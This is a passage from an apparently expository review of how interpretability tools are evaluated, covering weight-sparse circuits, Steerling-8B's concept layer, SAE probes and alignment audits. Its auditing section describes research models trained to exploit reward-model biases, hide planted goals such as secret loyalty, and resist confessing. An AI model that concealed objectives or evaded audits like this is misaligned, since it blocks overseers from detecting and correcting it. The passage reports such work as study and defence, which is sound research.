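The clearest check is a null baseline. In the real task, the model reads a phrase such as "when leo ran to the beach" and has to continue with "he" or "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which makes no sense as English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so the real behaviour did score better than the nonsense, but a circuit of 30 nodes would still look impressively small.

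A pruned circuit can do something that the full model doesn't do, even though it consists entirely of parts of that model. Suppose one node raises the score for "is" by 3 after a male name, and another lowers it by 3. Their effects cancel in the full model, which never predicts "is" there. If pruning removes the second node and keeps the first, the pruned model will predict "is" after male names.

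Pruning also changed what some parts did. In one circuit, an attention head that had attended to the name came to spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. In another, a node that had been active on male names became active on female names instead, with the opposite sign.

The fourth sign is whether a pruned circuit predicts how the original model behaves on new sentences. The model had to supply the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where it refers to the first name. All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two rules worked: use the gender of the first name, or the opposite gender to the second. On new sentences where both names had the same gender, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it must have been using something like the first rule. Drori repeated the pruning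 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the second rule and got the new sentences almost completely wrong.

LayerNorm may make misleadingly small circuits possible here by amplifying small activations, as it did for the hidden features in SoLU models. Pruning makes the final activations smaller, and LayerNorm scales them back up, so a few nodes can have as much effect as many did before. When Drori prevented this by using the original model's scaling factors, the circuits became much larger. This was only a partial fix, because they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

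Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but leaves open whether weight-sparse training is promising. The criticism is limited because Drori set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

In the comments on Drori's post, someone who had run similar experiments was surprised by this because they had usually found that averages gave smaller circuits. Another commenter had seen the same problem in a related method and proposed choosing the ablations adversarially. After the pruning program picks a circuit, an adversary chooses which of the other nodes to remove to try to make the circuit fail. A circuit that depends on a lucky choice of removals would then do badly. The adversary has to make the same choice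 for a whole batch of texts, because otherwise it could exploit noise to break even a faithful circuit.

Gao and colleagues' test of necessity doesn't establish that the pruned circuit uses its nodes as the full model does. Removing nodes that carry a name's gender will hurt the pronoun task either way. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because it correctly predicted how the unpruned model would behave on new inputs, a test that many of Drori's circuits failed. The 16-fold difference has less support, because the circuit sizes don't show how many of the circuits are faithful, or whether pruning misrepresents sparse and dense models to the same extent.

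### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing tasks in advance. They set a single nonzero weight to zero and find the tokens at which the model's predictions change most. A language model reads the passages containing these tokens and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. For example, one function returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

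To test a function $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where $f$ is true. They then do the reverse and remove it only where $f$ is true:

$$\text{recovery} = 1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the original model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, $L_f$ is the loss with the weight kept only where $f$ is true, and $L_{\neg f}$ is the loss with it kept only where $f$ is false. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004. If keeping it only where $f$ is true limits the rise to 0.00004, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where $f$ is false leaves a rise of 0.00036, the inverse is 0.1.

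A weight counts as interpretable if its best function has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and is true for no more than half of all tokens. This standard is looser than it seems. If a weight affects only the prediction at its own position, recovery and inverse add up to 1, so the second test adds nothing to the first. In three of the paper's examples, the sum is between 0.98 and 1.06. A function that is always true would pass both tests, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. So only the limit of half of all tokens guards against vague functions, and a function that is true for 40% of tokens could still pass.

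The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. To count in the last column, a weight had to do well on average over ten new samples of text, by a margin that noise is unlikely to explain.

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
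| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia 70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ratio between the pass rates of sparse and dense models grows as the test gets stricter. Even Pythia seemed to have some interpretable weights when researchers tested each function on the text used to write it, but almost none of those weights passed repeated tests. Pass rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which of four language models was used, but the ranking of the sparse and dense models stayed the same.

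The paper's most striking comparison covers only weights with a large effect on the loss. Up to 20–30% of these were interpretable in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in dense ones. The figure for dense models is imprecise because they had very few such weights, and the sample from Pythia had none. The difference between sparse and dense models is partly a result of sparsity itself. When a model uses fewer weights, each one tends to have a larger effect, which is easier to measure and describe.

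The two models trained on simple stories give the best comparison because they share an architecture. The Python model differs from Pythia in both training text and sparsity. The descriptions also have to be short pieces of code about nearby tokens, which may suit regularities in Python particularly well. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a function predicts when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight does.

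Sparse training doesn't reward a weight for having a short description, so these pass rates are fairly independent of the training objective, unless they also count weights that are zero. The paper says that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have explanations, because a weight of zero trivially does nothing. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and 15% of the rest are interpretable, then 99.15% of its weights count as explained, nearly all of them because of the sparsity constraint.

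### Steerling-8B's concept layer

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, is instead constrained to pass its final predictions through a layer of named concepts. Before training it, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a library of 33,732 concepts and an automated annotator that marks which ones appear in each short passage of the training text. The model then learned to predict these labels as well as the text.

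The layer takes the last activation vector $h$ and splits it into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i$$

Here $k_i$ is how active known concept $i$ is, and $K_i$ is its direction. The vector $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum over unknown concepts, which have no labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the last step of the model is linear, the score for each possible next token splits into the same three parts. A score of 4 might consist of 1.5 from known concepts, 2 from unknown ones and 0.5 from the remainder.

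This split is exact because the remainder is defined as $h-\hat{k}-\hat{u}$, so the exact sum isn't evidence that the concepts mean anything. The parts would add up even if the concept activations were random. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the model could rely mostly on the remainder, and they discourage this by randomly switching off parts of it during training.

The concept layer makes the immediate effect of an edit predictable. If someone raises $k_i$ by 0.5 and leaves the other parts alone, each token's score changes by half the overlap between $K_i$ and that token's output direction. No later layer can alter this change, because the concept layer comes last. But an ordinary network computes how active each concept is, and the concept layer doesn't reveal how. Madsen and colleagues state that they don't claim to have made the whole model understandable.

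Steerling also differs from most language models because it is trained to fill in masked tokens. Researchers can measure how much an input word matters by replacing it with a mask and seeing how the output changes. This test is fairer for Steerling than for an ordinary model because masks appear throughout Steerling's training, whereas a masked input would be unlike anything in the ordinary model's training.

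### Which of Steerling's metrics are independent

Madsen and colleagues report that four measures of interpretability improved as they trained models with more compute. Three of them closely follow parts of the training objective:

| What improved | What training already rewards |
|---|---|
| The model predicts concept labels more accurately | Predicting those labels |
| Known and unknown concepts are more clearly separated | Keeping the parts independent |
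| Concepts carry more of the prediction, and the remainder less | Relying less on the remainder |
| The words linked to a concept match its name better | Nothing directly, though learning the labels should help |

The top three results are still worth reporting, because models can fail to learn what they were trained to do, and these results suggest that the concept constraints become easier to satisfy as models grow. But they can't show that Steerling is more interpretable than an ordinary model, because an ordinary model has no concept layer to score.

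They can also miss serious faults. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The model could predict the "sports" label perfectly and still change how it writes about men and women when someone turns the concept up.

The accuracy of the labels matters too, because a model that predicted every label correctly would also reproduce the annotator's mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 5, a language model rated the relevance of the annotator's labels to new passages at 2.94 on average, compared with 3.62 for the original tags from which Guide Labs built the library.

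The measure in the bottom row is the most independent. A language model judges whether a concept's name fits the words associated with it, such as those that become more likely when someone strengthens the concept. The model being tested could predict the labels well and still do badly on this measure. As with other automated scores, the judge may accept a name that is too broad.

### What the human study tested

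To check that its concept names make sense to people, Guide Labs ran a study in two stages. For each concept, the researchers listed the words that are unusually common in passages with that label. A word's score was

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)}$$

so a word that makes up 2% of the words in passages about a concept and 0.1% of words overall has a lift of 20.

In the first stage, nine people saw only these words for 100 concepts. They named each concept themselves and rated how recognisable it was. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27%, and an incoherent list in 17%.

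In the second stage, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' library | 3.98 |
| Another person in the study | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's classification | 2.08 |
| A deliberately generic phrase | 1.62 |

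The test of the names is well designed. The wrong names act as null baselines, and their low scores show that people weren't accepting just any plausible name. However, the test is small, because only about one in a thousand concepts reached the second stage.

The study also tests the library rather than the model. The names and word lists come from the annotated text, so the result would have been the same if Guide Labs had never trained Steerling. To test the model, people would need to compare the names with the texts on which the model's concepts are active, or with the changes in its output when someone alters a concept.

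### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs measured how much the concept layer reduces performance in two ways. In the more informative test, it trained a series of smaller models with and without the layer, at compute budgets spanning a factor of a thousand. It did this for both models that fill in masks and ordinary models that write from left to right, so it could separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the training method. Madsen and colleagues describe the reduction as a small offset that stays fixed as models scale.

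A forecast based on the smaller models came within 0.11 of Steerling-8B's loss, an error of about 12% in perplexity, since $e^{0.11}$ is about 1.12. The forecast is reasonable, but if training for interpretability worsened the loss by less than this, the effect would be hard to see in a single large model.

The other comparison is with open models of similar size. Steerling came within about 10% of their average benchmark score, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but it is weak evidence of how much the layer hurts performance, because the other models also differed in training data and design. Nobody trained an 8-billion-parameter Steerling without the layer on the same text.

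The developer, Guide Labs, made all of these measurements itself. An outside team could check the central claim by repeating the comparison at one compute budget with tests that Guide Labs didn't choose.

### STEM's editable token vectors

STEM, a transformer design from 2026, is claimed to be editable. In an ordinary MLP, the same weight matrices process every token. STEM replaces one of these matrices with a table that holds a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary. Someone who wants the model to treat "Spain" as "Germany" can swap the vectors for the two words without running a gradient search or changing the prompt.

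Training doesn't reward the model for responding well to swaps, so a successful swap is independent evidence. But to show that STEM is more editable than an ordinary transformer, researchers would need to put a large set of edits, not just a few striking examples, through the same tests of generalisation and locality that they apply to ROME and its successors.

The design also suggests which side effects to test for. Each vector belongs to a token, so swapping it affects every sentence in which the token appears. This is suitable for replacing one country with another, but not for changing Spain's capital while leaving its population alone. Changing the vector for "Tower" to edit the Eiffel Tower could also affect Tower Bridge, because the two names share a token.

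STEM's swaps should also be compared with replacing "Spain" with "Germany" in the prompt, which is easy and works in any model. To offer an advantage, the swaps would have to do something that editing the prompt can't, such as changing one layer's contribution while the rest of the model still processes "Spain".

### How the cases compare

The table separates the claims by how much the evidence depends on what training had already imposed.

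| Case | What training constrained | What the test measures | Independent of the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse models, circuit size | The number of nonzero weights | Edges in pruned circuits | Partly, since fewer weights leave fewer edges to count |
| Weight-sparse models, long lists | The number of nonzero weights | Whether the full model fails where the circuit predicts | Yes |
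| Single weights | The number of nonzero weights | Whether a short rule predicts when a weight matters | Mostly, if zeros don't count |
| Steerling, first three metrics | Concept labels, separation and the remainder | How well the model meets those same aims | No |
| Steerling, match between words and names | Concept labels | Whether a judge thinks the words fit the name | Mostly |
| Steerling, human study | Nothing, because the names came before the model | Whether people accept the names | Yes, but it doesn't test the model |
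| STEM | One vector per token in part of each edited layer | Whether swapping vectors has the intended effect | Yes, but it needs a comparison with other ways of editing |

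## Practical tasks: predicting, debugging and auditing a model

If a tool helps people understand a model, people with it should do better at some task than people without it. Researchers can test this by giving people, or software agents, the same task with and without the tool. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the tool's output clear.

Explanation utility is the gain in predicting what the model will do. Debugging utility is the gain in finding a fault and fixing it without causing another:

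$$U_{\text{explain}} = P(\text{right prediction}\mid\text{tool}) - P(\text{right prediction}\mid\text{no tool})$$

$$U_{\text{debug}} = P(\text{fault fixed}\mid\text{tool}) - P(\text{fault fixed}\mid\text{no tool})$$

Suppose 200 people each predict one decision of a model that approves loans. Of the 100 who see an explanation of the model, 70 are right, compared with 60 of the 100 who don't. The explanation utility is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 23, so the explanation could still be useless. Now suppose 40 engineers, half of them with a debugging tool, try to stop the model from rejecting people who recently changed jobs. If 12 of the 20 with the tool succeed, compared with 8 of the 20 without it, the debugging utility is 20 points, with an even wider interval.

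An explanation can help someone predict a model's decisions without helping them change the model. For example, someone who learns that the model rejects people who recently changed jobs can predict its decisions better, but may not know which weights or training data to change.

The group without the tool should have the best ordinary method available, such as prompting the model and reading its answers. Otherwise the experiment can show only that the tool is better than no method.

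### SAEs against simple probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs help people build better probes, using 113 yes-or-no datasets that asked, for example, whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. The study compared SAEs with methods that need no SAE, whereas the sparse probing benchmark compares SAEs with one another.

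The ordinary probes used the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, chosen the same way as in sparse probing.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose among methods as a practitioner would, by keeping the one that did best on validation data (labelled examples held back from training). They then measured that choice on separate test data, once with five ordinary methods to choose from and once with SAE probes added. Choosing on the test data would have favoured whichever side had more methods, because one of them would probably do well by luck.

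With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance if it sometimes scores best on the validation data by luck.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions. If a latent already represents the right concept, a classifier should need only a few examples to find it. They tried four such conditions:

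| Condition | What the researchers changed | Effect of using SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% of examples were "yes" | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels were random errors | No meaningful gain |
| Different test texts | Translations, altered names and harder versions of 8 datasets | Often worse than an ordinary probe |

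A label that passes tests on English text can fail in another language. A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent tracked the English phrase and didn't fire on the French one.

The study also shows how a weak baseline can create an apparent advantage. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones when the SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers let the ordinary probes learn which tokens to use, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%, which shows that much of their advantage had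 come from using the whole text.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, the two lead researchers call these results "substantially more negative" than the ones they had posted a few months earlier. They also compared eight SAE designs on a smaller model. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

Probing is still a proxy for usefulness. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of a model's true features might give probes only a small advantage.

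### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar comparison on a practical task, detecting when a user intends harm. They trained probes on harmful and ordinary requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for example because they asked how many words a harmful request contained. A harder test used datasets and jailbreaks that weren't in the probes' training data.

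The ordinary linear probe, which could use the whole activation, had an AUC of 0.999 on the harder test and beat the SAE probes. The researchers had expected the SAE probes to do better. They thought a probe limited to a few latents would have to rely on the main concepts, while one that could use the whole activation might learn accidental clues from the training data. Single latents did much worse than the linear probe and couldn't even fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did well on new examples similar to the training data but fell behind on the harder test. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half the gap.

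Part of the problem was that the SAEs had thrown away information. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. With the original SAEs, this lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the harder test, so testing only on familiar data would have missed most of the loss.

The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority for now because of its own negative results and those of other groups, including the steering results in AxBench. Smith and colleagues still think SAEs have some use, but they doubt that SAEs will transform interpretability and suspect that the field has invested too much in them.

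This task could show that SAEs did worse than the probe but could hardly have shown that they did better, because the probe already scored 0.999. It is also unclear why the SAEs did worse. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Alternatively, the SAEs may have missed the relevant concepts, or represented accidental clues as clearly as real ones.

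### Finding faults in a dataset

SAEs were more useful for finding problems in the training data. When Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests, one seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences between the sets before the final comparison. That probably helped the linear probes too, so the published scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

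Kantamneni and colleagues saw something similar in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it was also most active on punctuation.

This shows that the ordinary method can reveal the fault, but the researchers already knew what to look for. Smith and colleagues aren't sure they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read the data themselves. To test properly how useful each method is for debugging, researchers would need to plant faults in many datasets, give each analyst one method and the same amount of time, and count how many faults they find.

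A latent for ungrammatical text gave a more ambiguous result. It often fired on sentences that a standard dataset labelled as grammatical, and many of these were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models classified 25% of a sample of the labels as wrong. The latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences. But the two were about equally accurate on the corrected labels overall, so the latent must have done worse than the probe on sentences whose original labels were right. The latent could still help someone find suspicious labels.

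### Auditing models for hidden behaviour

An auditor looks for bad behaviour in a model without knowing in advance what that behaviour is. To measure success, researchers plant a behaviour and see whether someone else can find it.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes an experiment of this kind that Anthropic ran in 2025. The company trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model.

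Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but a software agent can repeat the same audit many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It solved Anthropic's game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

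Much of that gain could come from having more attempts. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance, would include at least one success about 43% of the time:

$$1-(1-0.13)^4 \approx 0.43$$

A comparison between tools should therefore allow the same number of attempts with each.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* calls interpretability tools and semantic search "key" to winning the game. Semantic search finds passages in the model's training data by meaning, so only auditors who have that data can use it. The result also comes from just one model with one hidden objective.

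*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and didn't disclose it when asked directly. An investigator agent audited the models with 13 sets of tools.

The most effective tools used another language model to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, without needing access to that model's activations. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, interpretability tools could help, but mainly with the easier models. That limits their value, because auditors most need help with models that hide their behaviour well.

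Audit success also depended heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made audits harder still. A tool's success rate therefore depends partly on the test models. Researchers planted the behaviours in all of these models deliberately, so real problems that arise by accident in ordinary training could be easier or harder to find.

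Tools that produced accurate evidence when tested alone often failed to help the agent. The agent might not use the tool enough, might not separate the useful evidence from the noise, or might not turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. Even moderate losses at each stage add up. Suppose a tool produces useful evidence in 80% of audits, the agent notices it in 60% of those, and it then reaches the right conclusion half the time. The tool leads to success in only

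$$0.8\times0.6\times0.5 = 0.24$$

or 24% of audits. Making the tool's evidence perfect would raise this to 30%, while an agent that drew the right conclusion 80% of the time would raise it to about 38%. These figures are invented, but they show why a tool's score on its own is a poor guide to its value in an audit.

Interpretability tools seemed more important in Anthropic's original game than in *AuditBench*, and the reason is unclear. The later result is more convincing as a general finding because it covers more models. Both results also depend on the agents available at the time, and an auditor that used the evidence better might get more from the same tools.

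### Experts correcting a decision model

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, tested whether experts could correct a system's decisions by editing its parameters. Their system first gets a language model to list the factors that matter for a decision, such as an applicant's employment and credit history. The language model then judges how likely an outcome is under many combinations of those factors, using words such as "likely". From these answers the system fits a logistic model:

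$$P(\text{approve}) = \sigma\Big(c+\sum_j w_j q_j+\sum_{j<k} v_{jk}\,q_j q_k\Big)$$

Here $q_j$ is 1 if factor $j$ is favourable and 0 if it isn't, $w_j$ is the factor's weight, $v_{jk}$ is the extra effect of factors $j$ and $k$ together, $c$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. To remove credit history from the decision, an expert sets its weight to zero, along with the weights of any pairs that include it. In the paper's example, this raises an applicant's chance of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%.

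For the user study, He and colleagues took 100 cases that their system had got wrong, 20 from each of five datasets. Experts looked at the factors and removed or added some, which corrected 38 of the errors. Giving equivalent feedback as written instructions to a language model that reasons step by step corrected 12.

The difference of 26 points is too large to be explained by the choice of cases. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 15 to 37 points. But only three experts ranked the factors by importance in the earlier stage of the study, so it is less clear how well other people would do.

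The study also doesn't show whether the edits improved the system overall. All 100 cases were errors and every decision had two options, so any edit that changed a decision also corrected it. The same edit could have made correct decisions wrong. On average across the five datasets, the largest version of the system was right 78.6% of the time, or about 367 right answers for every 100 wrong ones. If an edit corrected 38 of the 100 wrong answers but made 38 of the 367 right ones wrong, about one in ten, accuracy would stay the same. A better test would apply each edit to a mixture of right and wrong decisions.

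The experts edited only the added logistic model. Setting one of its weights to zero always removes that factor's direct effect. But the language model still assigns each factor's value based on the application, so a bad credit history could make it less likely to describe someone's employment as stable. The exclusion test by He and colleagues held the other factors constant, so it could not have detected this indirect effect. Their results are evidence that a simple decision layer is easier to correct than a prompted model, but they don't show whether the language model itself is any more editable.

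### The tool, the user and the text

If participants choose whether to use a tool, the more skilled ones may be more likely to use it, so better results may reflect their skill rather than the tool. Assigning the tool at random prevents this, but skill can still change the size of the effect. The tool may not help beginners who find its output too hard to read, or experts who already find the task easy. An average over all participants could then hide a large benefit for people in between.

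Someone who gets an hour's lesson with a new tool has also spent an hour thinking about the model, so the comparison group should get an hour's practice with its own method.

The text that a tool displays can also give the answer away. Many tools show passages on which a latent fires, and a user may solve the task by reading the passages and ignoring the latent. A third group can separate these effects. In this invented example, all three groups audit the same model:

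| What the auditors get | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 30% |
| Chat and passages found by ordinary text search | 50% |
| Chat and passages found with labelled latents | 55% |

The latents seem to add 25 points over chat alone, but ordinary search would have added 20 of those. Researchers could add a fourth group whose latents have shuffled labels, as Chen did with explanations. If that group also reached 55%, the labels wouldn't be helping.

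### Whether usefulness is the right test

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability by what people can do with it. They call work actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions outside interpretability research that they wouldn't otherwise have made. They would grade work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well experiments support that action. They also want methods compared with prompting and fine-tuning, because a method can beat every other interpretability method and still be worse than a simple prompt.

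Part of their argument is that a finding that works in a realistic setting is less likely to be an artefact of one method of analysis. They say researchers can currently publish a new method without showing that it is useful. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough.

David Bau, an interpretability researcher, has defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. Some of Orgad and colleagues' own examples support him. Work that described MLPs as key-value memories proposed no particular action but led towards methods for editing facts. Research on induction heads (attention heads that help a model continue patterns from earlier in a text) influenced the design of the Mamba architecture. Orgad and colleagues accept Bau's point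 and don't ask for every study to have an immediate use.

This is a good reason to keep funding basic research, but it doesn't support the claim that a particular tool is useful now. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* makes the same distinction, arguing that future SAEs may prove valuable but that this is no reason to think current ones are.

Defenders of SAEs can also object that researchers have tested them on the wrong tasks. A linear probe needs labelled examples of something people already suspect, while an SAE might reveal something nobody thought to look for. This is a fair objection to the probing results, and Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious failures. *AuditBench* comes closer to testing that use, and its interpretability tools helped mainly with easier models. Smith and colleagues also argue that if SAEs were a major advance,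 it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. One failure doesn't settle the matter, but the objection gets weaker as researchers try more tasks and SAEs still don't beat those methods.

A tool can also be useful without explaining how the model works. Google DeepMind's linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, but it doesn't show how Gemma recognises them or whether that information affects its refusals. A company that only wants to flag such requests can use the probe anyway. To find out why Gemma refuses some harmful requests and answers others, researchers would still have to change its activations and see how its responses change.
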